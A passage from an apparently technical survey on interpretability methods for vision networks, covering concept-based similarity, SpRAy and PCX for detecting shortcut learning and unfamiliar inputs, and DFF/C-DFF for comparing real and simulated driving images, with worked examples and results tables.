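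The result also depends on the percentile used to set the threshold. In their later benchmark, Safaei and colleagues found that the simulated images from one generator passed 62% of the time with the threshold at the 75th percentile and 92% of the time with it at the 95th. They recommend a manual review when results are this sensitive.

### Concept shift

The concept shift lists the difference between two score vectors for each concept, which a single distance or similarity value does not show. The shift from A to B is (−2, 2, 0), and the shift from A to C is (4, 0.5, 1), an increase in every concept. The squared shifts add up to the squared Euclidean distance, so stripes and grass each account for half of the squared distance between A and B. The shift does not explain cosine similarity in this way. A and C have a cosine similarity of 1 despite the large shift between them, so an analyst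 who uses cosine similarity should scale both vectors to the same length before subtracting.

For a whole dataset, C-DFF averages the shifts across pairs and lists the concepts with the largest increases and decreases. If a concept's score rises by 2 in half of the pairs and falls by 2 in the rest, its average shift is zero. C-DFF therefore also reports quantiles for each concept, which would reveal this spread.

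### Similar influence and similar representation

Two inputs can have similar activations even when different concepts determine their outputs. In the flamingo example, the class weights were 1.5 for feathers, 2 for red colour and 0 for grass. Suppose one picture has activations of 2, 0 and 10, and another has 0, 2 and 10. The cosine similarity of their activations is 0.96, because both contain a lot of grass. The cosine similarity of their contributions is 0, because only feathers contribute to the class score in the first picture and only red colour does in the second.

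Measurements on real networks also suggest that the two kinds of similarity differ. Across three driving networks, Safaei and colleagues found rank correlations of at most 0.20 in absolute value between distance in internal activations and distance in important pixels. For two of the networks, noise could partly explain the low correlations, since another method of finding the important pixels gave very different distances. For the third, the two methods agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87, so the low correlation with activation distance is more convincing.

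To compare networks, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, first test how well one network's activations predict another's concept activations. They then use integrated gradients to measure separately how much those concepts contribute to decisions.

*But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, 2026) presents CSIM, a measure that compares only representations. It is the cosine similarity of two images' concept activations, which a sparse autoencoder extracts from DINOv3. Users can change the weight of each concept. For pairs of striped and plain clothes, the average similarity was 0.55. Setting the weights of the relevant concepts to zero raised it to 0.72, and keeping only those concepts lowered it to 0.40. Contribution scores also reweight activations, but their weights come from the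 classifier.

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, divide the similarity of two images among concepts. They remove each concept from one image's embedding (the activations an image model produces for that image) and measure how much the similarity falls. They then do the same with the other image's embedding and add the two falls. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, stripes ranked first, but the contrast between garment and background was also in the top five.

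Their completeness theorem applies when the similarity is the dot product a₁ · a₂ and the concepts reproduce both embeddings exactly. The importances then add up to twice the similarity. The proof takes three steps:

1. Removing concept i from the first embedding subtracts u₁ᵢvᵢ, where u₁ᵢ is its activation and vᵢ its vector. The dot product falls by u₁ᵢ(vᵢ · a₂).
2. The terms u₁ᵢvᵢ add up to a₁, so these falls add up to a₁ · a₂.
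3. The same argument for the second embedding gives another a₁ · a₂.

If the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the activations of A and B, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 1), have a dot product of 8. The importances are 4 for stripes, 10 for grass and 2 for snout, which add up to 16.

The theorem does not extend to cosine similarity, because removing a concept also changes the length of the vector. The cosine similarity of the same activations is 0.63, and the importances are −0.04, 0.13 and 0.09, which add up to 0.19 instead of twice the similarity, 1.26. Real autoencoders also leave a reconstruction error, so the sum is only approximate even for a dot product.

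Roberts and colleagues therefore also tested the importances empirically, by fitting a linear regression that predicts the similarity of two images from the importances of 1,500 concepts. On new pairs, the regression explained 94% of the variation in cosine similarity and 87% of the variation in Euclidean distance. With 2,000 concepts the predictions failed completely, probably because 2,400 training pairs were too few to fit so many weights. The successful predictions show that the importances contain enough information to recover the score, but not that each importance is correct, because the regression can reweight them.

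A concept can increase the similarity between two images even if only one of them contains it. In one test, removing a truck from a collage made the collage less similar to one with a car in the truck's place, probably because trucks and cars share features such as wheels and windows.

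## Comparing an input with the usual pattern of its class

Researchers can compare a picture with the way the network usually recognises its class, rather than with another picture. They first have to find the usual pattern, and a class may have several, some of which are mistakes. An early method for finding these patterns was to sort heatmaps of important pixels into groups.

### Clustering heatmaps

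In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses well, but heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that for some pictures it relied mainly on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened this classifier's evidence for "horse", and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

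Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Test accuracy does not reveal the problem if the test pictures contain the same tags.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
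2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps to form a graph, and use spectral clustering to divide the graph into groups with few links between them.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the graph, which indicates that the groups are well separated.

A person then inspects the groups. The horse images for the Fisher vector classifier formed four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in portrait-format pictures, hurdles and other riding equipment, and a tag in landscape-format pictures.

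SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the team had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network only takes square pictures, so the team had padded the borders of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

The two groups for the horse tag suggest that the method is sensitive to position. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found the same problem in a network that detects melanoma. Heatmap clusters picked out a black circle left by microscopes, which always surrounds the skin lesion. Pictures with rulers were scattered across the heatmap clusters but formed a group when the team clustered the relevance scores of internal channels. Those scores contain one number per channel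 and no positions.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to rank classes by how separable their clusters are, so that people can check the most suspicious classes first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses it to label which pictures contain a misleading cue. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups, though Delzer and Bender, who ran the study, knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

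Lapuschkin (2024) pointed out in the talk *From Concepts to Prototypes* that SpRAy also cannot place a single new picture in an existing group. That makes it useful for auditing a dataset but not for checking predictions as they arrive.

### From clusters to prototypes

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX, can check new predictions. Dreyer and colleagues first posted the method in 2023. It uses the score vectors of internal concepts and fits a probability model to each class:

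1. For every training picture of class k, compute the score vector ν. The concepts are neurons or channels, and the scores are their normalised LRP contributions to the logit of class k.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors:

   pₖ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Each component N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μᵢ and covariance matrix Cᵢ. The weights λᵢ sum to 1.
3. Treat each component as a prototype. Its centre μᵢ is a typical score vector, which the analyst can illustrate with the nearest training picture.
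4. For a new picture, compute the score vector ν and its log-likelihood, Lₖ(ν) = log pₖ(ν). A value that is low for the class means the prediction is unusual.
5. Find the component with the highest density at ν and subtract its centre: Δ = ν − μᵢ.

The last step gives a concept shift in which the class prototype replaces the second picture. Positive entries mark overused concepts, meaning those the model uses more for this input than is usual for the class, and negative entries mark underused ones.

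The log-density of one component is

log N(ν; μ, C) = −½ [d² + log det C + n log 2π]

where d is the Mahalanobis distance from ν to μ and n is the number of concepts. The term log det C lowers the density of components that spread over a wide range.

A mixture is useful because the average of two usual patterns can be unusual. Suppose that water supplies about 5% of the score for flamingos on land and 25% for flamingos in water, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each group, and that the groups are equally common. A single Gaussian fitted to all the pictures would peak at 15%, making a picture with that share seem the most typical, although few pictures in either group are near 15%. A mixture of two Gaussians, with shares written as fractions, gives a log-likelihood of 1.4 at 25%, 0.1 at 15% and −3.1 at 40%. These values have no absolute meaning, so the analyst compares them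 with those of the class's training pictures.

In some other work, a prototype is a typical part of an object, such as a beak. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) builds prototypes of parts into a new network. PCX works on a network that has already been trained, and its prototypes describe whole predictions.

### Relevance scores or activations?

The same procedure would work with activations in place of relevance scores. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet classes, reporting results for 20 classes and three networks. Two of their tests measure how well the vectors separate different patterns.

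Coverage is the accuracy in the test described earlier, which assigns each picture to one of eight classes from the same animal family. Each class has one prototype, and random guessing would give an accuracy of 12.5%.

To test outlier detection, they added pictures from five more classes of the same family and checked whether these received lower likelihoods. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of true positives against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen picture from the eight known classes gets a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen outlier. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

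The table shows the results, averaged over layers. For activations, it gives the better of two ways of combining the values at different positions.

| Network | Coverage, relevance | Coverage, activations | Outliers, relevance | Outliers, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56.4 | 27.5 | 70.9 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5 | 41.6 | 78.8 | 60.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.3 | 36.1 | 82.8 | 60.2 |

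Relevance scores were clearly better in both tests, but part of the advantage may come from how they are computed. A relevance vector describes the contributions to one class's logit, so it contains information about that class that the activations lack. The tests show that relevance scores separate classes well, but they are weaker evidence that the scores separate different ways of recognising the same class.

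Activations had the advantage of producing more consistent prototypes than relevance. Across prototypes fitted to different subsets of the pictures, the cosine similarity on VGG-16 was 99% for activations and 92% for relevance. But the activation prototypes spread over nearly all the concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. In a deletion test that removed concepts in the order given by the nearest prototype, relevance did only slightly better than activations on VGG-16, with a score of 12.2 against 11.9.

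### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier gives every input one of its labels, so a network trained only on birds will label even a photograph of a kitchen as a bird. Researchers call inputs like this photograph out-of-distribution. PCX can detect them by computing each input's log-likelihood for the predicted class and rejecting the input if the value is too low.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this by showing pictures of scenes, places, textures and ImageNet objects other than birds to networks trained to recognise 200 bird species. They ran similar tests on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and for the first 50 classes of ImageNet. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three networks and four sets of unfamiliar pictures.

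| Method | Birds | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX with Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX with log-likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

Softmax confidence is the probability the network gives its top class. The Energy method adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm, so it mostly reflects how high the largest logits are. The Mahalanobis method measures distances between activations.

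PCX did best on birds, but Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Energy's poor average on birds is mostly due to one network, EfficientNet, where it scored 70.8. On the other two networks it averaged 95.7 against 98.5 for PCX, a much smaller gap than the one between the averages in the table. PCX discards the overall strength of the evidence when it normalises the scores, while Energy mostly measures that strength, so the two probably detect different signs that a picture is unfamiliar.

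The results suggest that the score vectors matter more than the covariance matrix when data are scarce. On the bird dataset, which has only about 30 training pictures per species, plain Euclidean distance did almost as well as the log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, the log-likelihood was better by 6.3 points. The team used only one prototype per class in these tests, so the results don't show whether using several would help.

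### Flamingos, cartons and ties

The flamingo picture described earlier, with more water and less red than usual, had a log-likelihood slightly below the ordinary range. Its nearest prototype represents flamingos standing in water, but water contributed more than usual even for that group. The network relied on a familiar pattern more heavily than usual, and it labeled the picture correctly.

Low likelihood often has a harmless cause. Dreyer and colleagues also found correctly labelled outliers, such as an ostrich behind a fence and a bald eagle hanging in a room as an exhibit. The fence contributed strongly to the "ostrich" prediction, unlike in the prototype, and concepts for the shape of the head were missing. A low likelihood is therefore a reason to check a prediction, and the concept shift shows which concepts to examine.

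The "carton" class had problems in both its typical and its unusual predictions. With a single prototype, the most characteristic concept was a watermark in Chinese that covered the whole picture. A cluster of training pictures far from the prototype showed cats sitting in cartons, and features of the cats raised the "carton" logit. The network gave these pictures a high probability of being cartons, so softmax confidence would not have singled them out.

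In the third case, a VGG-16 network labelled a blurred picture from a dataset of scenes as "Windsor tie". PCX failed to recognise the picture as unfamiliar because its score vector was close to a prototype of that class. The concept shift showed that the picture and the prototype both relied heavily on a concept for blur, which the network had learned from the many low-resolution pictures of ties in its training data. The close match therefore exposed a fault in the network that would affect other blurred pictures too.

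### The number of prototypes

The analyst chooses how many prototypes to fit, and the choice affects what counts as unusual. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted more prototypes for the class "carton", cats in cartons got their own prototype. A new picture of a cat in a carton would then match a usual pattern instead of being an outlier, even though the network would process it the same way as before.

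Using more prototypes describes a class in more detail. A single prototype for "fireboat" shows a boat spraying water, while four distinguish boats with and without spray. Coverage and outlier detection also improve, and each prototype involves fewer concepts. But the prototypes become less stable from one subset of pictures to another, and they predict the network's behaviour only slightly better. In the deletion test, more prototypes helped to identify the first 10% of concepts to remove, but made no significant difference over the whole test.

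Covariance matrices are already hard to estimate from few pictures, and extra prototypes make them less reliable still. Dividing 30 pictures of a bird species among four prototypes leaves seven or eight for each. The log-likelihood requires the inverse of each matrix, but a matrix estimated from so few pictures cannot be inverted without some adjustment. Dreyer and colleagues list this instability and the lack of an automatic way to choose the number of prototypes as limitations.

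One remedy is to use Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance matrix. In the outlier test with related animal classes, this lowered the AUC from 82.8 to 77.7 on EfficientNet and from 70.9 to 69.0 on VGG-16. The drop was largest with few prototypes.

Alternatively, all clusters can share one covariance matrix, which can then be estimated from all the data. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) studies a detector of this kind, the relative Mahalanobis distance. The detector compares how well a data point fits each cluster with how well it fits a single "background" Gaussian for all the data. A point that fits the background better than every cluster is probably an outlier. Under certain conditions, the detector's score is almost perfectly correlated with the outlier probability from a Dirichlet process mixture, a model that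 does not fix the number of clusters in advance. Applying the same approach to concept score vectors would address both limitations, but the match proved in the paper assumes clusters of equal size with the same covariance, and the cats in cartons were a small minority of their class.

### When the usual pattern is wrong

A pattern with a high likelihood was common in training, but it may still be a poor basis for the label. A carton picture with the Chinese watermark, for example, would count as typical by this measure. Methods that only detect outliers miss the most successful shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on many training pictures becomes part of the model's normal behaviour.

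Pahde and colleagues showed this with heart recordings. They added static noise to one channel of half the recordings of patients with an enlarged left ventricle, then trained a network to recognise this and other conditions. The network learned to use the noise, and when the team added noise to all the test recordings, its false positive rate for the condition rose from 0% to 43%. PCX grouped the noisy recordings under a prototype with high scores for two neurons that respond to the noise, and this prototype covered 50% of the test data. An expert who inspected it could see the problem, but a filter that only rejected unlikely predictions would have accepted the predictions for these recordings because they looked like ordinary cases.

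PCX also showed which prototypes relied on cues that the team had added, which were a timestamp in pictures of the digestive tract and extra brightness in chest X-rays. It was less successful with pacemakers, which are more common in X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. No prototype stood out, because all of them had high scores for a neuron that seemed to respond to such objects. If every prototype contains the same shortcut, comparing prototypes with each other will not reveal it, nor will a concept shift from a prototype to a new picture that contains it. SpRAy did find a separate cluster of pictures with pacemakers when applied to the same network's internal relevance scores.

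The usual pattern of a class may also mix relevant and misleading concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used a language model to judge which concepts were relevant to each behaviour of several image classifiers. The classifiers relied largely on relevant concepts, but a significant proportion of the explanations also included misleading ones, such as water for ships, and VGG had the most. A class may therefore have no prototype free of misleading concepts, in which case an analyst has to judge each concept in a prototype separately.

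Errors in the data can produce prototypes too. Dreyer and colleagues found a tiger prototype in the ImageNet class "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, that came from the many mislabelled pictures in the training data. It was the closest match for a correctly labelled picture of a sleeping tiger cat. The model underused concepts for a cat's eyes and head, which is reasonable because the cat's eyes were closed.

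An analyst therefore has to inspect the prototypes before using them to approve new predictions. This takes far less work than inspecting every prediction, and the analyst can mark a faulty prototype so that any picture assigned to it triggers a warning.

### PCX's results today

Later studies have extended PCX to new tasks, with encouraging but limited evidence. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, applied it to networks that mark flooded areas and detect cars in drone images. They found four prototypes for cars: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurred cars. The blurred cars made up 11% of the training examples, and their typical score vector pointed nearly opposite to the average for all cars (cosine similarity −0.98). The team suggests warning users about any detection assigned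 to this group.

In one example, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because a concept for the side windows of white vehicles contributed far more than in the nearest prototype. The method should catch this kind of error, but one example does not show how often it would. In the same study, deletion and insertion tests confirmed that LRP scores identify the important concepts much better than activations, which were only slightly better than a random order.

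These studies and Pahde's all involve the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, whose researchers developed PCX, so independent tests would be valuable. The 2023 detection results also need a newer comparison, because the rival methods in that test date from 2016 to 2020. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists more than a dozen later methods, including NNGuide and SIRC, which combine distances with the classifier's confidence, and SPROD, which is designed to remove misleading features from the prototypes. PCX's average of 98.0 on birds shows that concept scores contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs, but not that PCX is competitive with today's detectors. Its clearer advantage is that it shows which concepts were responsible for a result.

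Other recent methods also aim to make detection interpretable, but replace PCX's neurons with concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are less likely to mix unrelated patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK autoencoder. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) finds the concepts that are most active on average in each class and combines their vectors into one. For a new picture, it adds the predicted class's vector to the last layer's activations and measures how much that class's logit changes. As with sensitivity scores, this change can differ between pictures with the same label only if a later step is nonlinear.

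In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) compare two pictures by counting the neurons that are on for one and off for the other. They use neither influence scores nor class prototypes. In the type of network they study, if two pictures produce the same on/off states in all neurons after a given layer, the network applies the same linear calculation to both from that layer to the logits.

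The method describes a group by taking a picture's 5 to 10 nearest neighbours by this count and selecting the 9 to 15 neurons whose states best distinguish them from other pictures. One group contained pictures of oboes and stages that all showed a person with a stick. Such a group can include pictures from more than one class, which helps explain why a network confuses those classes. However, the on-off pattern doesn't record how active each neuron is, so two pictures can share a calculation and still differ greatly in how much each concept contributes to the result.

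## Comparing matched real and simulated images

Comparing an image with a second picture of the same scene is more exact than comparing it with a prototype of a whole class. Such pairs are common in research on self-driving cars, where engineers test a network on a simulated copy of a real road and need to know whether it treats the copy like the original.

Testing an automated driving system only on roads would take too long. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. A simulator can repeat a rare hazard as often as necessary,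 at lower cost and in many parallel runs.

However, simulators differ from reality. If a simulator is too easy, a system may pass its tests and then fail on the road. If it contains artefacts, engineers may waste time on failures that would never happen outside it. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated, mixed and real-world tests and concluded that simulation is necessary but not enough by itself.

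Researchers usually check a simulator by comparing a system's inputs or outputs. Of the studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 compared driving behaviour such as speed, 37 compared vehicle dynamics such as acceleration, and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Their list of metrics has no category for the evidence a network used.

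### The same output from different evidence

*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system commands a 20-degree left turn for both the real and simulated versions of a scene, but does so because of a pedestrian in the real image and a right-turn sign in the simulated one. If engineers then moved the simulated pedestrian to see how the system reacts, they would learn little about the real car.

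Statistics over many tests have the same weakness. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that estimates from real and synthetic data can be close even when the two sets of tests detect very different failures.

An earlier study, *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024), used heatmaps to examine the evidence that two driving networks relied on. It used image-translation networks to make simulated scenes look more realistic, then computed heatmaps for the driving networks. It kept the pixels above half of the maximum intensity and compared them with the parts of the image that mattered for the task, such as vehicles or lanes. Common measures of image quality did not consistently track the networks' behaviour, so images that look realistic may still not test a network realistically. The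 heatmap score measures whether a network uses the right objects, so it can miss a change from one irrelevant cue to another.

Safaei and colleagues instead proposed Decisive Feature Fidelity (DFF), which directly compares the evidence in the two images. Despite its name, DFF is a distance, so a lower value means a closer match. It suits simulated scenes meant as exact copies. If engineers deliberately add a hazard or change the weather, they would expect the evidence to change too.

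### Finding the evidence

In October 2026, Safaei and colleagues added named concepts to this comparison in Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity, or C-DFF. The method first looks for a counterfactual, a slightly altered version of the image that gives a different output. Starting from the image x, an optimiser adjusts a copy x′ to make this quantity as small as possible:

J(x′) = (s(x′) − t)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′)

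Here s(x′) is the network's output, summarised as one number, and t is a target value. The first term pulls the output towards the target and the second keeps the change small. TV, or total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the third term discourages speckled changes. The weight w increases halfway through, so the early steps mostly move the output towards the target and the later ones reduce the change. The network stays fixed throughout.

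The evidence at each pixel is the size of the change, averaged over the three colour channels:

M = (|Δred| + |Δgreen| + |Δblue|) / 3

If the search changes a pixel's red value by 0.06, its green value by 0.03 and its blue value by 0, the evidence at that pixel is 0.03.

This map is closest to a sensitivity score, because the smallest change that moves the output by a given amount alters the pixels that affect it most. However, the map's values are larger overall when the output is less sensitive. Suppose the output depends on a single pixel and, in the real image, rises by 2 for each unit of brightness. Raising the output by 0.1 then takes a change of 0.05. If the output rises by only 1 per unit in the simulated image, the same increase takes a change of 0.1, so the evidence doubles although the sensitivity halves. Within one image, more evidence in one region than in another suggests more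 influence. But if every region scores higher in the simulated image than in the real one, the output may just be harder to change there.

Unlike the two later studies, the 2025 version of DFF searched for the smallest set of pixels to replace with plausible content and averaged the result over several random starts. Its distances are therefore on a different scale from theirs.

### From pixels to concepts

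The concepts in C-DFF are the 19 labels, such as "road" or "sky", that an outside program called Mask2Former assigns to pixels. C-DFF then reduces both the evidence and the labels to a grid of 16 × 16 cells. Each cell holds the average evidence of its pixels and one label. The score of concept k is the average evidence in its cells:

cₖ = (sum of the evidence in cells labelled k) / max(1, number of those cells)

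The 1 prevents division by zero, so a concept that is absent from the grid scores 0. The distance between the real image and the simulated one is the mean squared error between their score vectors:

C-DFF = (1/K) Σₖ (cₖ(simulated) − cₖ(real))²

where K is the number of concepts. For example, a grid of only six cells might contain three cells of road, two of sky and one of car:

| Concept | Evidence, real | Evidence, simulated | Score, real | Score, simulated | Concept shift |
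|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.04, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Sky | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Car | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

With these three concepts, C-DFF is (0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0) / 3, or about 0.0004. Values from real images are just as small, because a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 when squared.

DFF compares the two evidence maps cell by cell without using the labels, again by mean squared error. In the example it is 0.0034 / 6, or about 0.0006. C-DFF and DFF can give different results. If the simulated road cells had evidence of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04, and nothing else changed, the average for road would still be 0.04. C-DFF would be 0, but DFF would be 0.0004 because the evidence has moved within the road.

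The grid is coarse for small objects. In an image of 1,248 × 376 pixels, each cell covers about 78 × 24 pixels, so a distant traffic sign may not get a cell of its own. If the sign gets a cell in the real image but not in the simulated image, its score there is zero regardless of what evidence the network used.

### Concept shifts on KITTI

KITTI contains recordings from a car driving on real roads, and Virtual KITTI 2 contains simulated copies that follow the same camera path frame by frame. According to Lambertenghi and Stocco, the original Virtual KITTI took the positions of objects on the road from the recordings, but its designers placed trees, buildings and minor roads by hand. If Virtual KITTI 2 kept that layout, some changes in the evidence from the background could arise because the simulated scenery differs from the real scenery.

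Safaei and colleagues compared 2,126 pairs of images from five driving sequences, using three sequences to set thresholds and two for testing. They tested a steering regressor, which predicts a steering value instead of a class, and YOLOP, a network with two output branches, called heads, one for marking the drivable area and one for the lane lines. For each head, s is the average probability over the whole mask.

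The table shows the largest average concept shifts. A positive value means that a concept has more evidence in the simulated images.

| System | Largest increases | Largest decreases |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | terrain (+0.0097), wall (+0.0094), sky (+0.0076) | traffic sign (−0.0090), truck (−0.0062), building (−0.0048) |
| Drivable area | car (+0.0030), pole (+0.0030), wall (+0.0025) | building, fence, truck |
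| Lane lines | wall (+0.0020), sky (+0.0018), pole (+0.0007) | terrain, fence, traffic sign |

Engineers can use such a list to decide where to start. Walls gained evidence for all three outputs, so the way the simulator draws walls is an obvious thing to check.

The steering shifts are the largest and the least reliable. In a check of 50 simulated images, the searches for the steering network ended a median of 0.40 from their target, and the team counted a search as converged only if it ended within 0.08. The searches for the two YOLOP heads ended within 0.01. Many of the steering maps therefore show changes made by searches that failed to produce the intended output. The decrease for traffic signs also depends on objects that fill few grid cells.

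For the drivable area, differences within individual pairs were much larger than the average shifts. The mean distance on the test pairs was 0.000125, equivalent to a difference of about 0.011 in every concept, while the largest average shift was 0.003. Much of the difference within pairs evidently cancels out in the average, so correcting the average shift would leave most of that difference in place.

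Errors by the labelling program can also look like shifts. Virtual KITTI 2 comes with true labels, which allowed a partial check. For the lane-line head, replacing the predicted labels with the true ones changed the average distance only slightly, from 0.000023 to 0.000025. The real images had no equivalent labels, so the check could not be repeated on them.

Similar evidence did not guarantee similar outputs either. For the drivable area, 97% of the test pairs passed the lower of the two C-DFF thresholds, but the areas the network marked as drivable in the real and simulated images overlapped by only 45% on average (shared area divided by combined area).

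### Ten image generators

The next study, by Safaei and colleagues in November 2026, tested the relation between outputs and evidence more thoroughly. Ten image generators each produced a simulated counterpart for each of 96 KITTI images, which gave 2,880 comparisons across three outputs. The generators were diffusion models with an added network, called a ControlNet, that makes the picture follow a given street layout. All ten learned to reproduce the Virtual KITTI 2 images. Three were also trained to match a driving network's output on the real image, three to lower DFF, and three to lower C-DFF, while the tenth had no extra goal.

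If similar outputs usually came from similar evidence, pairs with high output agreement would have a low DFF, and the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF would be strongly negative. The first row of the table gives the main result, and the other rows give results for the same test under different conditions.

| Images and evidence maps | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
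| 96 pairs, ten generators | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| The same pairs, without three failed generators | +0.29 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 60 pairs from two other scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| The same 60 pairs, evidence from gradients | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 images, 2025 version of DFF | −0.21 | −0.09 | +0.13 |

None of the correlations is strong. The steering correlation in the main test even has the wrong sign, because images with closer steering values had evidence that differed slightly more. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.34, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it within these scenes. But the correlation nearly disappeared in the two other scenes and had the opposite sign in the 2025 study, so it is probably specific to the images used.

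LPIPS, a measure designed to reflect how people perceive differences between images, also correlated weakly with DFF, at most 0.22 in absolute value. This is less surprising given that LPIPS compared each generated image with the Virtual KITTI 2 image that the generator had tried to reproduce, while DFF compared it with the real photograph.

The study is about pairs whose outputs match closely, but the benchmark contains few of them. Output agreement ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. For steering, an agreement of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 between the two predicted values, more than twice the target change in the evidence search. The correlations therefore mostly describe how evidence varies among pairs whose outputs differ.

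The team also found that 426 of the 2,880 cases (14.8%) ranked high on appearance and output agreement but badly on evidence. The expected rate would be 13.5% if the two rankings were unrelated. The excess is small but statistically significant, so pairs that did well on appearance and output were slightly more likely than the rest to do badly on evidence. Checks on appearance and output do not filter these cases out, since a reliable filter would have brought the rate close to zero.

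The benchmark's concept shifts differ from those in the October study. Evidence from poles had increased for both YOLOP heads on the Virtual KITTI 2 images, but it fell on average in the generated images, as did evidence from terrain, vegetation and traffic lights. Evidence from sky, buildings and fences rose, though these increases could be due to chance. The shifts may differ because the images came from different sources. The three generators trained on C-DFF were also penalized for evidence from sky, vegetation, buildings and terrain, so the averages partly reflect the training. Engineers will probably need to repeat the analysis for each simulator.

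### A planted cue

A meaningless measure would also produce a correlation near zero. Safaei and colleagues therefore tested whether DFF rises when a network is known to use the wrong evidence.

The team made two copies of the steering network and trained both further on road images with a small patch added in the top left. For the first copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering value and the road no longer predicted it, so the copy had to learn to use the patch. For the second copy, the brightness carried no information, so it had to keep using the road. Both copies learned what the team intended. The first copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch and barely changed when the road did. The second copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with those of the original network.

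On 60 new images, the team set the patch to encode the original network's own prediction. Now the first copy could reproduce the original's output by reading the patch, and the second could do so by using the road. Output agreement with the original was 0.66 for both, so a comparison of outputs could not tell them apart. DFF could:

| Network | Output agreement with the original | DFF from the original | Evidence in the patch, relative to its area |
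|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.9 |
| Copy that uses the road | 0.66 | 0.00023 | 0.7 |
| Copy that uses the patch | 0.66 | 0.00049 | 3.5 |

The distance was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch. On each of the 60 images, this copy also had more than twice as much evidence in the patch as the other copy did.

This result is the strongest support for the claim that DFF responds to a real change in what a network uses, but it also shows how blurred the maps are. The patch covered 4.9% of the image and received only 17% of the evidence, even though that is 3.5 times its share by area. The other 83% lay in parts of the image that hardly affected the output, so a concept can collect a good deal of evidence without mattering much to the network.

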